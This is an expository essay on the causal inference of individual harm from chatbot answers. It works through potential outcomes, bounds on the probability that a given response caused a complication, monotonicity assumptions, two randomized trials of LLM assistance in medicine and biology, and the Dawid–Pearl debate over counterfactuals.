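Chatbots do not normally assign responses by coin toss. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 users describe alarming symptoms, and that their complication rate is 70% under *a* and 30% under *b*. For the other 800 users, the rates are 20% and 5%. Complications would number 300 if everyone received *a* and 100 if everyone received *b*, which gives the 30% and 10% rates used throughout. A sensible system might give *b* to the 200 users with alarming symptoms and *a* to the rest. Complications would then follow 30% of the *b* responses in its log and 20% of the *a* responses. Someone who compared these figures would conclude that *b* raises the risk by 10 percentage points, even though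 it lowers the risk in both groups.

Imbens and Rubin give a medical example in *Causality*. Four patients would survive an average of six years with surgery or four years with a drug. A doctor who knows what would happen to each patient under either treatment gives each one the better treatment, so two get surgery and two get the drug. The surgery patients then survive a year less on average than the drug patients, even though surgery is better by an average of two years across all four.

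Analysts who have only a log can try to compare users who had similar symptoms but received different responses. This works if the recorded symptoms account for everything that influenced both the choice of response and the outcome, and if, for each set of symptoms, some users received one response and some received the other. The second condition fails here because nobody with alarming symptoms received *a*.

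### Two trials of access to language models

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to four groups. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios, named the conditions that might explain the symptoms, and chose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people was a search engine or a trusted website. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Each group gave 600 responses.

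| Group | Model alone: named a relevant condition | Model alone: chose the right care | Participants: mean number of relevant conditions named (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% | 0.42–0.54 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% | 0.39–0.50 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% | 0.34–0.43 |
| Control | – | – | 0.55–0.67 |

Participants who used a model named at least one relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, far less often than the models did alone. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the model groups combined (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). Participants chose the right level of care in 43% of all responses, and no model group differed significantly from the control group on this measure.

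The trial took place between August and October 2024, so the models it tested are now two years old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but they think it is unclear whether real users would benefit. The participants also only imagined having symptoms, so the trial measured their answers on a form rather than their health.

If a participant used GPT-4o and chose to stay at home when the doctors had agreed on an ambulance, nobody knows what she would have chosen with a search engine. Her other scenario does not help, because she used GPT-4o for that one too. The control group did better on average at naming conditions, but she might have made the same mistake with any source.

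In the other trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with little laboratory experience work on biology tasks in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Four people in the model group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62 (P = 0.759). This result is compatible with the models cutting the completion rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

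Hong and colleagues counted the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as not having completed the sequence, which kept the two groups as they were randomly assigned. Bean and colleagues left out people who did not finish, which could have made their groups less comparable, but similar numbers dropped out of each group after starting the task (26, 30 and 25 in the model groups and 20 in the control group).

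One of the four people who succeeded with the models might also have succeeded without them, as five people in the other group did. Someone who failed with the models might have succeeded with the internet alone, perhaps because a model misled her. If the models enabled a few people to succeed and made about as many others fail, the two completion rates would still be nearly equal. Both trials also measure the effect of access to a model, which is a policy effect in Fresh and Shin's terms, so neither isolates the effect of a single response.

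Holland recounts a 1935 argument between the statisticians Ronald Fisher and Jerzy Neyman over what it means for a treatment to have no effect. Fisher thought it meant that the treatment changes no unit's outcome, while Neyman thought it meant that the average effect is zero. As long as the averages were equal, Neyman considered it "uninteresting and academic" whether treatments changed the yields of single plots of land. A user who asks about her own complication is asking about the effect on a single unit.

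### The constant-effect assumption

Some people need to know the average effect. Holland's example is a state education director who wants the best reading programme for all first graders. A developer who must choose between *a* and *b* for everyone with chest discomfort is in much the same position. But Holland warns that if the effects vary widely and you care about one particular unit, the average "may be irrelevant, no matter how carefully we estimate it".

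The average effect applies to each unit if the treatment has the same effect on all of them, which Holland calls the assumption of constant effect. This assumption is weaker than unit homogeneity because it allows units to have different outcomes, as long as the treatment changes every outcome by the same amount.

The assumption cannot hold for complications in the chest case. With a yes-or-no outcome, an individual effect is −1, 0 or 1, so if it were the same for everyone, the average would also be −1, 0 or 1, and it is 0.2. (This again treats each user's outcome under each response as settled.)

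The assumption is more plausible for an outcome measured on a finer scale, such as the time until the user sees a doctor. Suppose that under *b*, half of users see one after 30 minutes and half after 120, and that under *a*, half see one after 120 minutes and half after 210. On average, *a* delays users by 90 minutes. It may delay everyone by 90 minutes, or it may delay the users who would have taken 30 minutes by three hours, to 210 minutes, and not delay the others at all. A randomized trial would produce the same figures either way.

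As a partial check on whether the effect is constant, Holland suggests dividing the population into subgroups and estimating the average effect in each. If *a* delays users under 50 by an average of 60 minutes and older users by 120, the effect is not constant. If the average is 90 minutes in both groups, a constant effect becomes more plausible, but each group may still contain users who lose three hours and others who lose nothing.

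Researchers can also test the assumption of a constant effect by comparing the spread of outcomes under the two responses. A constant delay would shift every user's time by the same amount and leave the spread unchanged, so a clear difference in spread would refute the assumption. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues, 2026) describes exact tests for variation in effects that rely only on the randomization. Passing such a test doesn't prove the effect is constant, because the two explanations of the 90-minute delay imply the same spread.

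Vegetabile (2021), in *On the Distinction Between "Conditional Average Treatment Effects" and "Individual Treatment Effects"*, gives an example in which the subgroup check would find nothing. Each unit's effect is 1 + x + z, where researchers measure x but not z. Units with a high x tend to have a low z, so the two cancel out and the average effect is 1 at every value of x. But z varies so much that the effect is negative for about 36% of units.

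### Conditional average effects

Even when the effect is not constant, researchers can get closer to our user by averaging over people who resemble her. The conditional average effect is

E[Y(a) − Y(b) | V]

where V stands for the characteristics that the researchers choose to hold fixed. Bi and colleagues use this formula to bring several kinds of average together. If V is empty, the result is the average effect over everyone, 20 points in the chest case. If V records whether the user described alarming symptoms, it is 40 points for the 200 users who did (70% minus 30%) and 15 points for the other 800. V can also include everything the researchers have measured. The individual effect does not belong to this family, because it is one user's own difference and not an average over a group.

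If our user described alarming symptoms, the best available average for her rises from 20 to 40 points. That difference may matter a great deal to whoever chooses the response. If ambulances are scarce, sending them to this group rather than to the other users prevents 40 complications per 100 users instead of 15. But the 40 points are still an average over 200 people, including some whom *a* harms and some whom it doesn't affect. Adding her age and blood pressure would place her in a smaller group, but that group's average could also combine different individual effects.

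A response can have little effect on the users at highest risk. Some users might have heart damage so severe that 90% have a complication under *a* and 88% under *b*. They are the users most likely to have a complication after *a*, but receiving *a* instead of *b* raises their average risk by only two percentage points. Bi and colleagues therefore distinguish groups defined by their prognosis from groups defined by how much they benefit from a treatment.

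Finer groups are also harder to study. Ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 profiles, so a trial with 10,000 users would have about ten people for each profile, five per response. The invented trial above was that size, and its estimate could fall anywhere between −20 and 60 points. Statistical models can combine data from similar profiles, but Bi and colleagues warn that very flexible models find differences that aren't there when the real differences are small. Searching through many subgroups also produces false differences. One remedy is to use some users to choose the subgroups and the others to estimate the effects.

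Two correct conditional averages can even disagree about the same person. In another of Vegetabile's examples, the individual effect is x₁² − x₂² + z² + 1. The three variables are independent of each other, each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and researchers measure all but z. Take someone for whom x₁ and x₂ both equal 2:

| Group she belongs to | Average effect in the group |
|---|---|
| People with x₁ = 2 | 5 |
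| People with x₂ = 2 | −1 |
| People with both | 2 |

Her own effect is z² + 1, which is at least 1, but we can't know its size without knowing z. A randomized trial could estimate all three averages correctly. The last average uses the most information about her, but that doesn't make it her own effect. Researchers often call such estimates "individual treatment effects", and Vegetabile wrote the paper to object to this.

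### When every conversation is its own group

A user who types freely supplies far more than ten characteristics. The user in our example might write that her chest feels tight, that it started after a curry, and that her father had a heart attack at 52. Probably nobody else has sent exactly that message. If researchers group users by their whole message, her group contains one user who received one response, so they have nobody to compare her with.

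They therefore have to decide which parts of the message matter. They could group her with people whose discomfort began after a meal, or with people who have a family history of heart disease. The average effect may differ between these groups, as it did for x₁ and x₂, and they cannot tell from the message alone which group is right.

The responses raise the same difficulty if the system writes each one afresh. *Supervised Learning Objectives for High-Dimensional Treatment Effects* (2026) points out that each text may occur only once in the data, so any estimate has to draw on related texts. In *Causal Inference for Human-Language Model Collaboration*, Zhang, Wang and Dhillon (2024) say that texts often violate the requirement that every treatment have some chance of occurring in every context. They add that the average effect of one exact text would be of little use anyway, since a sentence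 like "the prince proposed to the princess" makes no sense in a piece about animals. They propose estimating the effect of a small change in style, such as making a text more formal, because a writer can make that change almost anywhere. This gives a usable average effect for the style change rather than for any particular text.

Fixing the exact words of *a* and *b*, as in the chest case, avoids the problem that each response is unique, but the users and their messages still differ.

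Two participants in Bean and colleagues' trial described symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was told to lie down in a dark room, and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care. This is about as close to a matched pair as free text allows, but they were still two different people, so using the second participant's decision as the first one's missing outcome would require assuming unit homogeneity.

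## How far data can narrow the answer for one case

A trial of *a* and *b* puts bounds on the number of users whom *a* harmed but cannot give the exact number. In the chest case, it gives the separate distributions of Y(a) and Y(b), with complication rates of 30% and 10%, but not their joint distribution, which is how often each pair of values occurs in the same user. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) states that in medical trials each separate distribution is identified, meaning that enough data of this kind would fix it uniquely, but the joint distribution is not.

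### Two populations that fit the same trial

Let h be the share of users whom *a* harms, meaning those who would have a complication under *a* but not under *b*. The other users who have a complication under *a* would also have one under *b*, so their share is 0.3 − h. The rest of the 10% who have a complication under *b* are the users whom *a* helps, and their share is 0.1 − (0.3 − h), or h − 0.2. The remaining 0.9 − h would have no complication either way.

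None of these shares, including h − 0.2 and 0.3 − h, can be negative, so h must be at least 0.2 and at most 0.3.

| Type of user | Share | Fewest harmed | Most harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmed by *a* | h | 20% | 30% |
| Complication either way | 0.3 − h | 10% | 0% |
| Helped by *a* | h − 0.2 | 0% | 10% |
| No complication either way | 0.9 − h | 70% | 60% |
| Complication rate under *a* | | 30% | 30% |
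| Complication rate under *b* | | 10% | 10% |

The trial results fit two extreme populations and any population between them. In the one with the fewest users harmed, everyone who would have a complication under *b* would also have one under *a*. In the one with the most harmed, no user would have a complication under both.

These limits follow from the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. If two events have probabilities p and q, the probability that both occur is at least p + q − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of p and q. Here the events are a complication under *a* (0.3) and no complication under *b* (0.9), which again gives 0.2 to 0.3. The bounds are sharp, meaning that a population at either limit could match the trial's results exactly, so only further data or assumptions can narrow them.

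*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes two hypothetical treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. The second cures 80% and kills 20%. Both give a recovery rate of 80%, so a trial could not tell them apart. But half of the patients killed by the second treatment, or 10% of all patients, would have recovered without it, while the first treatment kills no one.

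The gap between net and gross effects also affects the number needed to treat, which doctors often quote as the number of people who must receive a treatment to prevent one bad outcome. The usual calculation divides 1 by the average effect, so replacing *a* with *b* for five users would prevent one complication. Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, object that "prevent" refers to individuals, so the divisor should be the share of people who benefit. That share is h, which puts the number between 3.3 and 5. The usual figure is correct only if *b* never causes a complication that *a* would have avoided.

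The same reasoning works for outcomes with more than two values, although the limits may be wide. In a hypothetical tuberculosis trial from Sawant and Stensrud, one sixth of untreated patients die and the rest keep a latent infection. With strong antibiotics, half are cured with side effects and half develop a highly drug-resistant form, which is worse than latent infection but better than death. The share of patients who do better with the antibiotics is between one half and two thirds, depending on which patients the drugs cure.

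### The probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

A user who received *a* and had a complication wants to know whether *b* would have spared her. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper that first appeared in 2000, give sharp bounds for this kind of question. They use two main quantities, which for response *a* are:

probability of necessity = P(Y(b) = 0 | received *a*, complication)

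probability of sufficiency = P(Y(a) = 1 | received *b*, no complication)

The probability of necessity is the chance that a user who had a complication after *a* would have avoided it with *b*. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that a user who stayed well after *b* would have had a complication with *a*. Tian and Pearl also define a probability of necessity and sufficiency, which is h, the share of the whole population who would have a complication with *a* but not with *b*.

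If a coin toss decided who received which response, the four types occur in the same proportions among users who received *a* as among all users. The probability of necessity is then h divided by 0.3, because, of the users who received *a*, 30% have a complication and a proportion h have one because of *a*. Swapping *a* and *b* gives the corresponding probabilities for *b*, so the trial provides a range for each of the four things that can happen to a user.

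| What happened | What the other response might have done | Calculation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, complication | avoided it | h / 0.3 | 67–100% |
| *a*, no complication | brought one | (h − 0.2) / 0.7 | 0–14% |
| *b*, no complication | brought one | h / 0.9 | 22–33% |
| *b*, complication | avoided it | (h − 0.2) / 0.1 | 0–100% |

A user who had a complication after *a* would more likely than not have avoided it with *b*, whatever the joint distribution is. A user who had a complication after *b* learns nothing from the same trial about whether *a* would have been better for her, because complications after *b* are rare enough that *a* could have prevented all of them or none.

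The lower limit of 67% equals 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the relative risk (the rate under *a* divided by the rate under *b*), here 3. The limit exceeds 50% when RR exceeds 2, a threshold courts have often used. But a real trial only estimates the rates. With 1,000 users per response, the 95% confidence interval for RR runs from about 2.4 to 3.7, so the lower limit could be anywhere from about 59% to 73%.

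### Help and hindrance in two trials

The same arithmetic shows what remains unknown after the two trials of access to language models. The table applies it to the core sequence of tasks in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, and to one task in that sequence, growing cells in culture. The model group succeeded more often at that task (P = 0.059). The last row covers the medical scenarios of Bean and colleagues and assumes that the rate was exactly 43% with and without a model.

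| Outcome | With models | Without | Succeed only with models | Succeed only without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence (Hong and colleagues) | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0–5.2% | 1.4–6.6% |
| Cell culture (Hong and colleagues) | 68.8% | 55.3% | 13.5–44.7% | 0–31.2% |
| Right level of care (Bean and colleagues) | 43% | 43% | 0–43% | 0–43% |

Both rates would be 43% if the medical models made no difference to anyone, but also if they corrected a wrong choice in 43% of cases and caused a wrong one in another 43%. Even the cell culture result, which favours the models by 13.5 points, is compatible with the models having caused nearly a third of participants to fail. These ranges treat the observed rates as exact. This matters most for the core sequence, where the groups differ by one person, so the 1.4% at the lower end of its last column is not evidence that the models hindered anyone.

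Chat transcripts give some reason to expect that the models helped in some cases and hurt in others. Hong and colleagues found that participants got usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but that the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for molecular cloning, another task. Participants with models made their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group and asked for the right ones about as often. A participant who ordered the wrong reagent on a model's advice might have found the right one by searching, or might have made a different mistake.

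### Monotonicity and advice

Assuming monotonicity reduces every range in the chest case to a single value. Monotonicity here means that *a* never prevents a complication that *b* would have caused, so the share helped by *a* is zero. Then h is exactly 0.2, the probability of necessity is 67%, and the probability of sufficiency is 22%. Epidemiologists often report 1 − 1/RR as the fraction of cases attributable to an exposure. Tian and Pearl point out that it has this meaning only under monotonicity and no confounding, and that researchers rarely state those assumptions explicitly. Without monotonicity, 1 − 1/RR is only a lower limit on that fraction.

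Monotonicity is easier to defend for a poison than for advice. Hardly anyone would claim that a poison also cures some of the people who swallow it. But advice works through what people do with it, and people react differently to the same words. One user told to call an ambulance might panic, drive herself to hospital and crash. Another might find the warning absurd and ignore the pain for a week, whereas if she had read that it was probably heartburn, she would have taken an antacid, noticed that it did nothing and gone to her doctor in the morning. A third might go to hospital and catch an infection on the ward. Monotonicity therefore looks like a poor assumption for *a* and *b*, even if such users are rare.

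A few exceptions to monotonicity do not change the answer much. If *a* helps 1% of users, h rises to 0.21 and the probability of necessity rises to 70%. Each further percentage point of users helped adds about 3.3 points to that probability. A reviewer who wrongly assumes monotonicity therefore understates how likely it is that *a* caused the complication.

Monotonicity is more plausible when a system's output leaves less room for interpretation. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) studies systems that give an expert a short list of possible answers to choose from. Monotonicity here means that an expert who would pick the right answer from one list would also pick it from a shorter list made by removing only wrong answers. Removing wrong answers seems unlikely to mislead anyone, though an expert might still read something into what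 the system removed. The paper also offers a weaker version that compares success rates instead of individual choices, which researchers can check by experiment and which still gives a bound on the average harm.

### Assuming how the two outcomes are related

Another way to get a single value is to assume that a user's two potential outcomes are independent, meaning that knowing Y(a) gives no information about Y(b). The share of users who would have a complication under either response is then 0.3 × 0.1, or 3%, so h is 0.27 and the probability of necessity is 90%. Independence is hard to believe across all users, because a badly diseased heart raises the risk under either response. *Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation* (2024) assumes either monotonicity or conditional independence within groups of similar people, and states that both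 assumptions may fail in practice.

One of the weaker alternatives it lists is a positive correlation between the potential outcomes. In the chest case, this means that users who would have a complication under *b* are more likely than others to have one under *a*. At least 3% of users would then have a complication under either response, so h is at most 0.27 and the probability of necessity is between 67% and 90%. Most doctors would probably accept this assumption for chest pain, because the same underlying disease causes the complications whichever response the user reads.

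### What characteristics of the user add

Measured characteristics can narrow the range without any assumption about how the two outcomes are related. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) derives narrower bounds from such measurements. *What's the Harm?* (2022) applies the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds within each group of similar people, then combines the groups.

Suppose that a watch records each user's heart rhythm before she writes, and that the trial gives these results per 1,000 users:

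| Heart rhythm | Users | Complications under *a* | Complications under *b* | Harmed by *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 250 | 240 | 70 | 170–180 |
| Normal | 750 | 60 | 30 | 30–60 |
| All | 1,000 | 300 | 100 | 200–240 |

Only 10 of the 250 users with an abnormal rhythm would stay well under *a*, so *a* can help at most 10 of them. At least 60 of the 70 who would have a complication under *b* would therefore also have one under *a*. For a user with an abnormal rhythm who received *a* and had a complication, the probability of necessity lies between 170/240 and 180/240, or 71% and 75%. This range is so narrow that knowing the joint distribution would add little. For a user with a normal rhythm, the range is 50% to 100%, which is wider than the range the researchers had before they looked at the watch.

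Not every characteristic narrows the range. Dividing users by whether they described alarming symptoms, with the rates given earlier (70% and 30% for those who did, 20% and 5% for the others), still leaves h between 0.2 and 0.3. For a user who described such symptoms, the lower limit of the probability of necessity falls from 67% to 57%. The new range is more accurate for her group, but it is wider.

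Facts about what happened after the response can help too. Suppose the user read *a*, called an ambulance anyway and still had a complication. If the response affects complications only through whether and when she calls, and if she would have made the same call at the same time after reading *b*, then she would have had the same complication, so her probability of necessity is zero. This is consistent with the 67%, which covers everyone who had a complication after *a*, most of whom presumably made no such call. But this reasoning relies on a causal diagram, a statement of which variables affect which others, and someone has to defend that diagram. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) uses incomplete knowledge of such a diagram to exclude some joint distributions and tighten the bounds.

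### Combining a trial with records of ordinary use

People who choose a treatment usually differ from those who avoid it, and Mueller and Pearl show that this difference can provide information about individuals. Suppose 10% of patients die in both arms of a drug trial. The drug may do nothing, or it may save 10% and kill another 10%. Now suppose nobody dies when patients decide for themselves whether to take it. If the drug did nothing, 10% would still die whatever they chose. So the drug must affect some patients, and those patients must somehow be choosing correctly.

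Their main example combines a trial of a hypothetical drug for a deadly disease with a survey of 2,000 women and 2,000 men. In the survey, 70% of each sex took the drug.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Trial: survived with the drug | 48.9% | 49% |
| Trial: survived without it | 21% | 21% |
| Survey: took the drug and survived | 378 of 1,400 | 980 of 1,400 |
| Survey: avoided the drug and survived | 420 of 600 | 420 of 600 |
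| Saved by the drug | 27.9% | 49% |
| Killed by the drug | 0% | 21% |

The trial results alone are consistent with the drug killing anywhere from none to 21% of either sex. In the trial, 49% of men survived with the drug, which corresponds to 980 out of 2,000. But 980 of the men who chose the drug survived, so none of the 600 who avoided it would have survived with it. The drug would therefore have killed the 420 of these 600 who survived without it, or 21% of all men. The trial also implies that 420 men in 2,000 would survive without the drug. The 420 survivors among those who avoided it already account for that number, so none of the men who took the drug would have survived without it, and it saved all 980 of those who lived.

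For women, the trial implies that 978 out of 2,000 would survive with the drug. Only 378 of those survivors were among the women who took it, so the other 600 must be the 600 women who avoided it. As with the men, nobody who took the drug would have survived without it. The drug therefore saved 378 women and would have saved the 180 who avoided it and died, a total of 558, or 27.9%, and it would have killed none.

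Mueller and Pearl adjusted the figures so that each range would shrink to a point, and they say that real data usually leave a range. The method also depends on consistency, which assumes that a person who chooses the drug would have the same outcome if a trial had assigned it to her. They acknowledge in a footnote that clinical experts rarely rely on this assumption, because taking part in a trial changes patients' expectations and trials recruit patients by strict health criteria. The survey and the trial must also cover the same population, or subtracting one set of survivors from the other is meaningless.

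A chatbot's log can serve as the survey, with the system choosing which response each user receives. In the log from the previous section, the system gave *b* to 200 users with alarming symptoms, of whom 60 had a complication, and *a* to the other 800, of whom 160 did. The trial implies that 100 users in 1,000 would have a complication if everyone received *b*. Sixty of those 100 received *b* in the log, so the other 40 are among the 800 who received *a*. Even if all 40 also had a complication after *a*, the other 120 of the 160 complications would not have happened under *b*. For a user who received *a* in ordinary use and had a complication, the probability of necessity is therefore at least 75%, compared with at least 67% from the trial alone. The analyst can calculate this without knowing whether the system responded to symptoms, or to which ones.

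The upper limit stays at 100%, and h for the whole population is still between 0.2 and 0.3. Tian and Pearl find such limits for any set of figures by dividing people into eight groups, according to the treatment they received and their two potential outcomes. The trial and the records fix certain sums of the groups' shares of the population, and a standard optimization method then finds the smallest and largest values of the quantity of interest consistent with those sums.

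### Assumptions that leave room for chance

So far, each user's outcome under each response has been settled in advance. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, let chance play a part, as Beckers did for a language model's choice of words. A user's hidden condition then fixes only her risk of a complication under each response, and the two outcomes are independent given that condition. Allowing for chance does not change the bounds by itself, because any joint distribution that arises with chance can also arise without it. But it makes it possible to state assumptions about risks, and Watson and Beckers derive sharp bounds for three of them:

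- Stochastic monotonicity means that the treatment never lowers anyone's risk of the outcome, though by chance a treated person may escape an outcome that she would have had untreated.
- The margin condition keeps every probability at least a chosen distance from 0 and 1, whatever a person's hidden condition.
- Soft exogeneity limits how far a hidden condition can shift a person's chance of receiving the treatment.

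Watson and Beckers illustrate stochastic monotonicity with the trial figures for men from the drug example but different records. In these records, 28% of all patients take the treatment and recover, 42% take it and don't recover, 14% recover without it, and 16% neither take it nor recover.

| Data and assumption | Patients who benefit | Patients harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Trial only | 28–49% | 0–21% |
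| Trial and records | 28–44% | 0–16% |
| With stochastic monotonicity | 28–39.5% | 0–11.5% |
| With ordinary monotonicity | 28% | 0% |

The records lower the upper limit on harm from 21% to 16%, and assuming stochastic monotonicity lowers it to 11.5%. This assumption can at most halve the limit given by the trial and records alone.

The gain is smaller in the chest case. With data from the trial alone, their formula gives a maximum for h of 0.3 − 0.1²/(1 − 0.3 + 0.1), or 0.2875. In the population that reaches this maximum, 20% of users have a complication if and only if they receive *a*, and everyone else has a 12.5% risk under either response. The share of users who have a complication under *b* but not under *a* is at most 8.75% instead of 10%, and the probability of necessity lies between 67% and 96%.

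The margin condition can also raise the lower limit. If every user has at least a 2% risk of a complication under each response and at least a 2% chance of avoiding one, h lies between about 0.216 and 0.292, and the probability of necessity between 72% and 97%. The lower limit rises because complications under *b* now involve some luck, so not all of them would recur under *a*. The condition may not hold, however, because a healthy 20-year-old with heartburn may well have a risk below 2%.

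Watson and Beckers report larger gains in tests where they knew the right answer. They fitted a model of education and income to data on 48,842 people and then hid age, which affects both. When they set the margin to its true value in the model, about 12 percentage points, the range for the probability of necessity shrank from 34 points wide to 7. They call that margin optimistic, because real hidden causes are more complex than a single split by age. In a test based on a job-search programme in Michigan, soft exogeneity narrowed the ranges by about 40%. Across 18 simulated populations, the median reductions were 44 to 46% for the margin condition and 24 to 32% for soft exogeneity. All these results used the true margin or the true limit on hidden influence, which an analyst with real data has to guess. If the guess is too optimistic, the range can exclude the truth, so Watson and Beckers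 recommend showing how the range changes with different guesses.

Soft exogeneity would not narrow the answer for the chatbot's log. The system never gave *a* to users with alarming symptoms and always gave it to the rest, so the chance of receiving *a* varied from 0 to 100%. An assumption loose enough to allow that range does not rule out any joint distribution.

### Assumptions that data can refute

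A simple test of monotonicity is possible when both a trial and records are available. If *a* never spares anyone a complication, the complication rate with any mixture of *a* and *b* must lie between the rate when everyone receives *b* and the rate when everyone receives *a*. The log has 220 complications among 1,000 users, and 22% lies between 10% and 30%, so the test does not rule out monotonicity. In Mueller and Pearl's example, 70% of the men survived when they chose for themselves, but only 49% would survive if all took the drug and 21% if none did, so monotonicity fails the test. Tian and Pearl note that a failure can also occur because the trial and the records cover different populations.

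Stochastic monotonicity passes or fails exactly the same test as ordinary monotonicity, so these data cannot distinguish the two, but the choice between them still affects the answer. For a user who received *a* in ordinary use and had a complication, the probability of necessity is exactly 75% under ordinary monotonicity and anywhere from 75% to about 98.5% under the stochastic version.

The next table lists the assumptions with their results for a user in the trial who received *a* and had a complication.

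| Assumption | Probability of necessity | Data that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment only | 67–100% | Evidence that the assignment was not random |
| Positive correlation | 67–90% | Records showing that fewer than 3% have a complication either way |
| Independence | 90% | Records showing that this share is not 3% |
| Margin of 2% | 72–97% | A group with a rate below 2% or above 98% under either response |
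| Stochastic monotonicity | 67–96% | An overall rate in the records outside 10–30% |
| Monotonicity | 67% | An overall rate in the records outside 10–30% |

Analysts often have records of ordinary use but no trial, and they may then assume that people received their treatments as if at random. A later trial can refute this assumption. The complication rate after *a* is 20% in the log but 30% in the trial, so the system's choice of response was related to the users' risk. Tian and Pearl also describe a stronger assumption, that the treatment received is unrelated to the pair of potential outcomes taken together, and no data can test it.

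*The Probability of Causation* explains that monotonicity concerns the pair of potential outcomes, so even when the separate rates are compatible with it, the data typically cannot show whether it holds. Mueller and Pearl list a few extreme cases in which the rates do settle the matter. For example, if no user ever had a complication under *b*, then *a* could not have prevented any, and *b* would have avoided every complication that occurred after *a*.

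## Whether there is a fact about what would have happened

For a user who received *a* and had a complication, the trial implies a probability of necessity between 67% and 100%. People who accept that range can still disagree about what it measures. On one view, Y(b), her outcome under *b*, has a definite value. She either would or would not have had a complication, and we just can't see which. On the other view, *b* would have given her some chance of a complication, and there is no further fact about whether she would have had one.

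### Dawid's objection

Potential-outcomes notation favours the first view. It gives Y(b) a single value, 0 or 1, for each user before anyone chooses a response, and the four types of user depend on this. Dawid (2000), in *Causal inference without counterfactuals*, objected that nobody can observe counterfactual outcomes or check analysts' assumptions about them, even though the conclusions may depend on those assumptions. He also called the approach fatalistic, because it treats each person's reaction to each treatment as settled in advance. For a user of the type "complication either way", this means it is settled before she types anything that she will have a complication whichever response she gets.

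The chest case shows why the first complaint matters. Assuming monotonicity gives a probability of necessity of 67%, assuming independence gives 90%, and the same trial data fit both assumptions. The two models therefore violate Dawid's rule, which he calls Jeffreys's law, that models should lead to the same inferences if no observation can distinguish them.

Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, add that potential outcomes make sense only if the present state of the universe and the laws of physics determine the whole future. Even then, they find it hard to accommodate an outside agent who freely chooses the treatment, or events that arise after treatment. A midnight call from the user's sister could determine whether the user goes to hospital, and it is a stretch to call that outcome a property the user already had when she wrote to the chatbot.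 In an interview with Vovk and Shafer, *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Dawid says he doesn't "regard the future as determined", particularly when his own actions may affect it.

The average effect does not depend on any of this, because it needs only the two separate rates. Dawid does not think that people can avoid counterfactuals altogether. He and Musio accept in their work that attribution requires them, and in the interview he says that his failure to escape them annoys him.

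### Replies to Dawid

In *Comment*, published with Dawid's article, Pearl (2000) argued that counterfactuals have as much empirical content as any scientific law. Ohm's law, for example, implies what the voltage across a resistor would have been if the current had been different. Nobody can measure the actual and the alternative current at the same moment, yet the law is easy to test.

Pearl answers the charge of fatalism by asking what determines a person's reaction to a treatment. If her identity alone determines it, the idea does look "horridly fatalistic". But her reaction could depend on all the conditions that might affect it, including her biology, her state of mind and whatever happens after the treatment. Her outcome is then an ordinary function of those conditions, including her sister's phone call. This removes the apparent fatalism, but it still assumes that a complete list of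 conditions would leave only one possible outcome. Pearl accepts that assumption, which he traces to Laplace, and says that only quantum phenomena might conflict with it.

He also offered Dawid a dilemma. A conclusion's dependence on untestable assumptions doesn't matter if the conclusion has no practical consequences, and if it does have them, they can be used to test it. For aspirin, researchers could follow people through several headaches and see whether those who took aspirin and recovered the first time are more likely than average to benefit the next time. They should be if people's reactions are stable, but they won't be if the outcome of each headache is independent of the last, with the same odds for everyone.

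That does test a claim, but the claim is about the next headache. Applying the result to the last headache requires assuming that the person has not changed, as Pearl acknowledges. With a serious complication, there is no such series of repeated episodes to test. The dilemma also seems to miss a case. Suppose a company compensates users in proportion to the probability that its chatbot caused their complication. The difference between 67% and 90% then matters a good deal to the user, but paying her produces no observation that would show which figure was right.

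Robins and Greenland, who commented in the same issue, thought that Dawid had focused too narrowly on randomized experiments in which everyone takes the assigned treatment. They argued that researchers cannot avoid counterfactuals, or something logically equivalent, in observational studies or in trials where people ignore their assignment. Pearl pointed to bounds on the treatment effect in such trials, which Dawid accepted. The populations that reach those bounds consist of people with fixed behaviour, such as those who would refuse the treatment whatever their assignment. Pearl compared counterfactuals to imaginary numbers, which help to prove theorems about real ones. This is a good reason to use counterfactuals in calculations, but it does not show that they describe facts.

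Glenn Shafer, another of the commentators, rejects counterfactuals as a foundation for causal inference, and he wrote from that position a year later in Shafer (2001), *Comments on "Estimating Causal Effects" by Maldonado and Greenland*.

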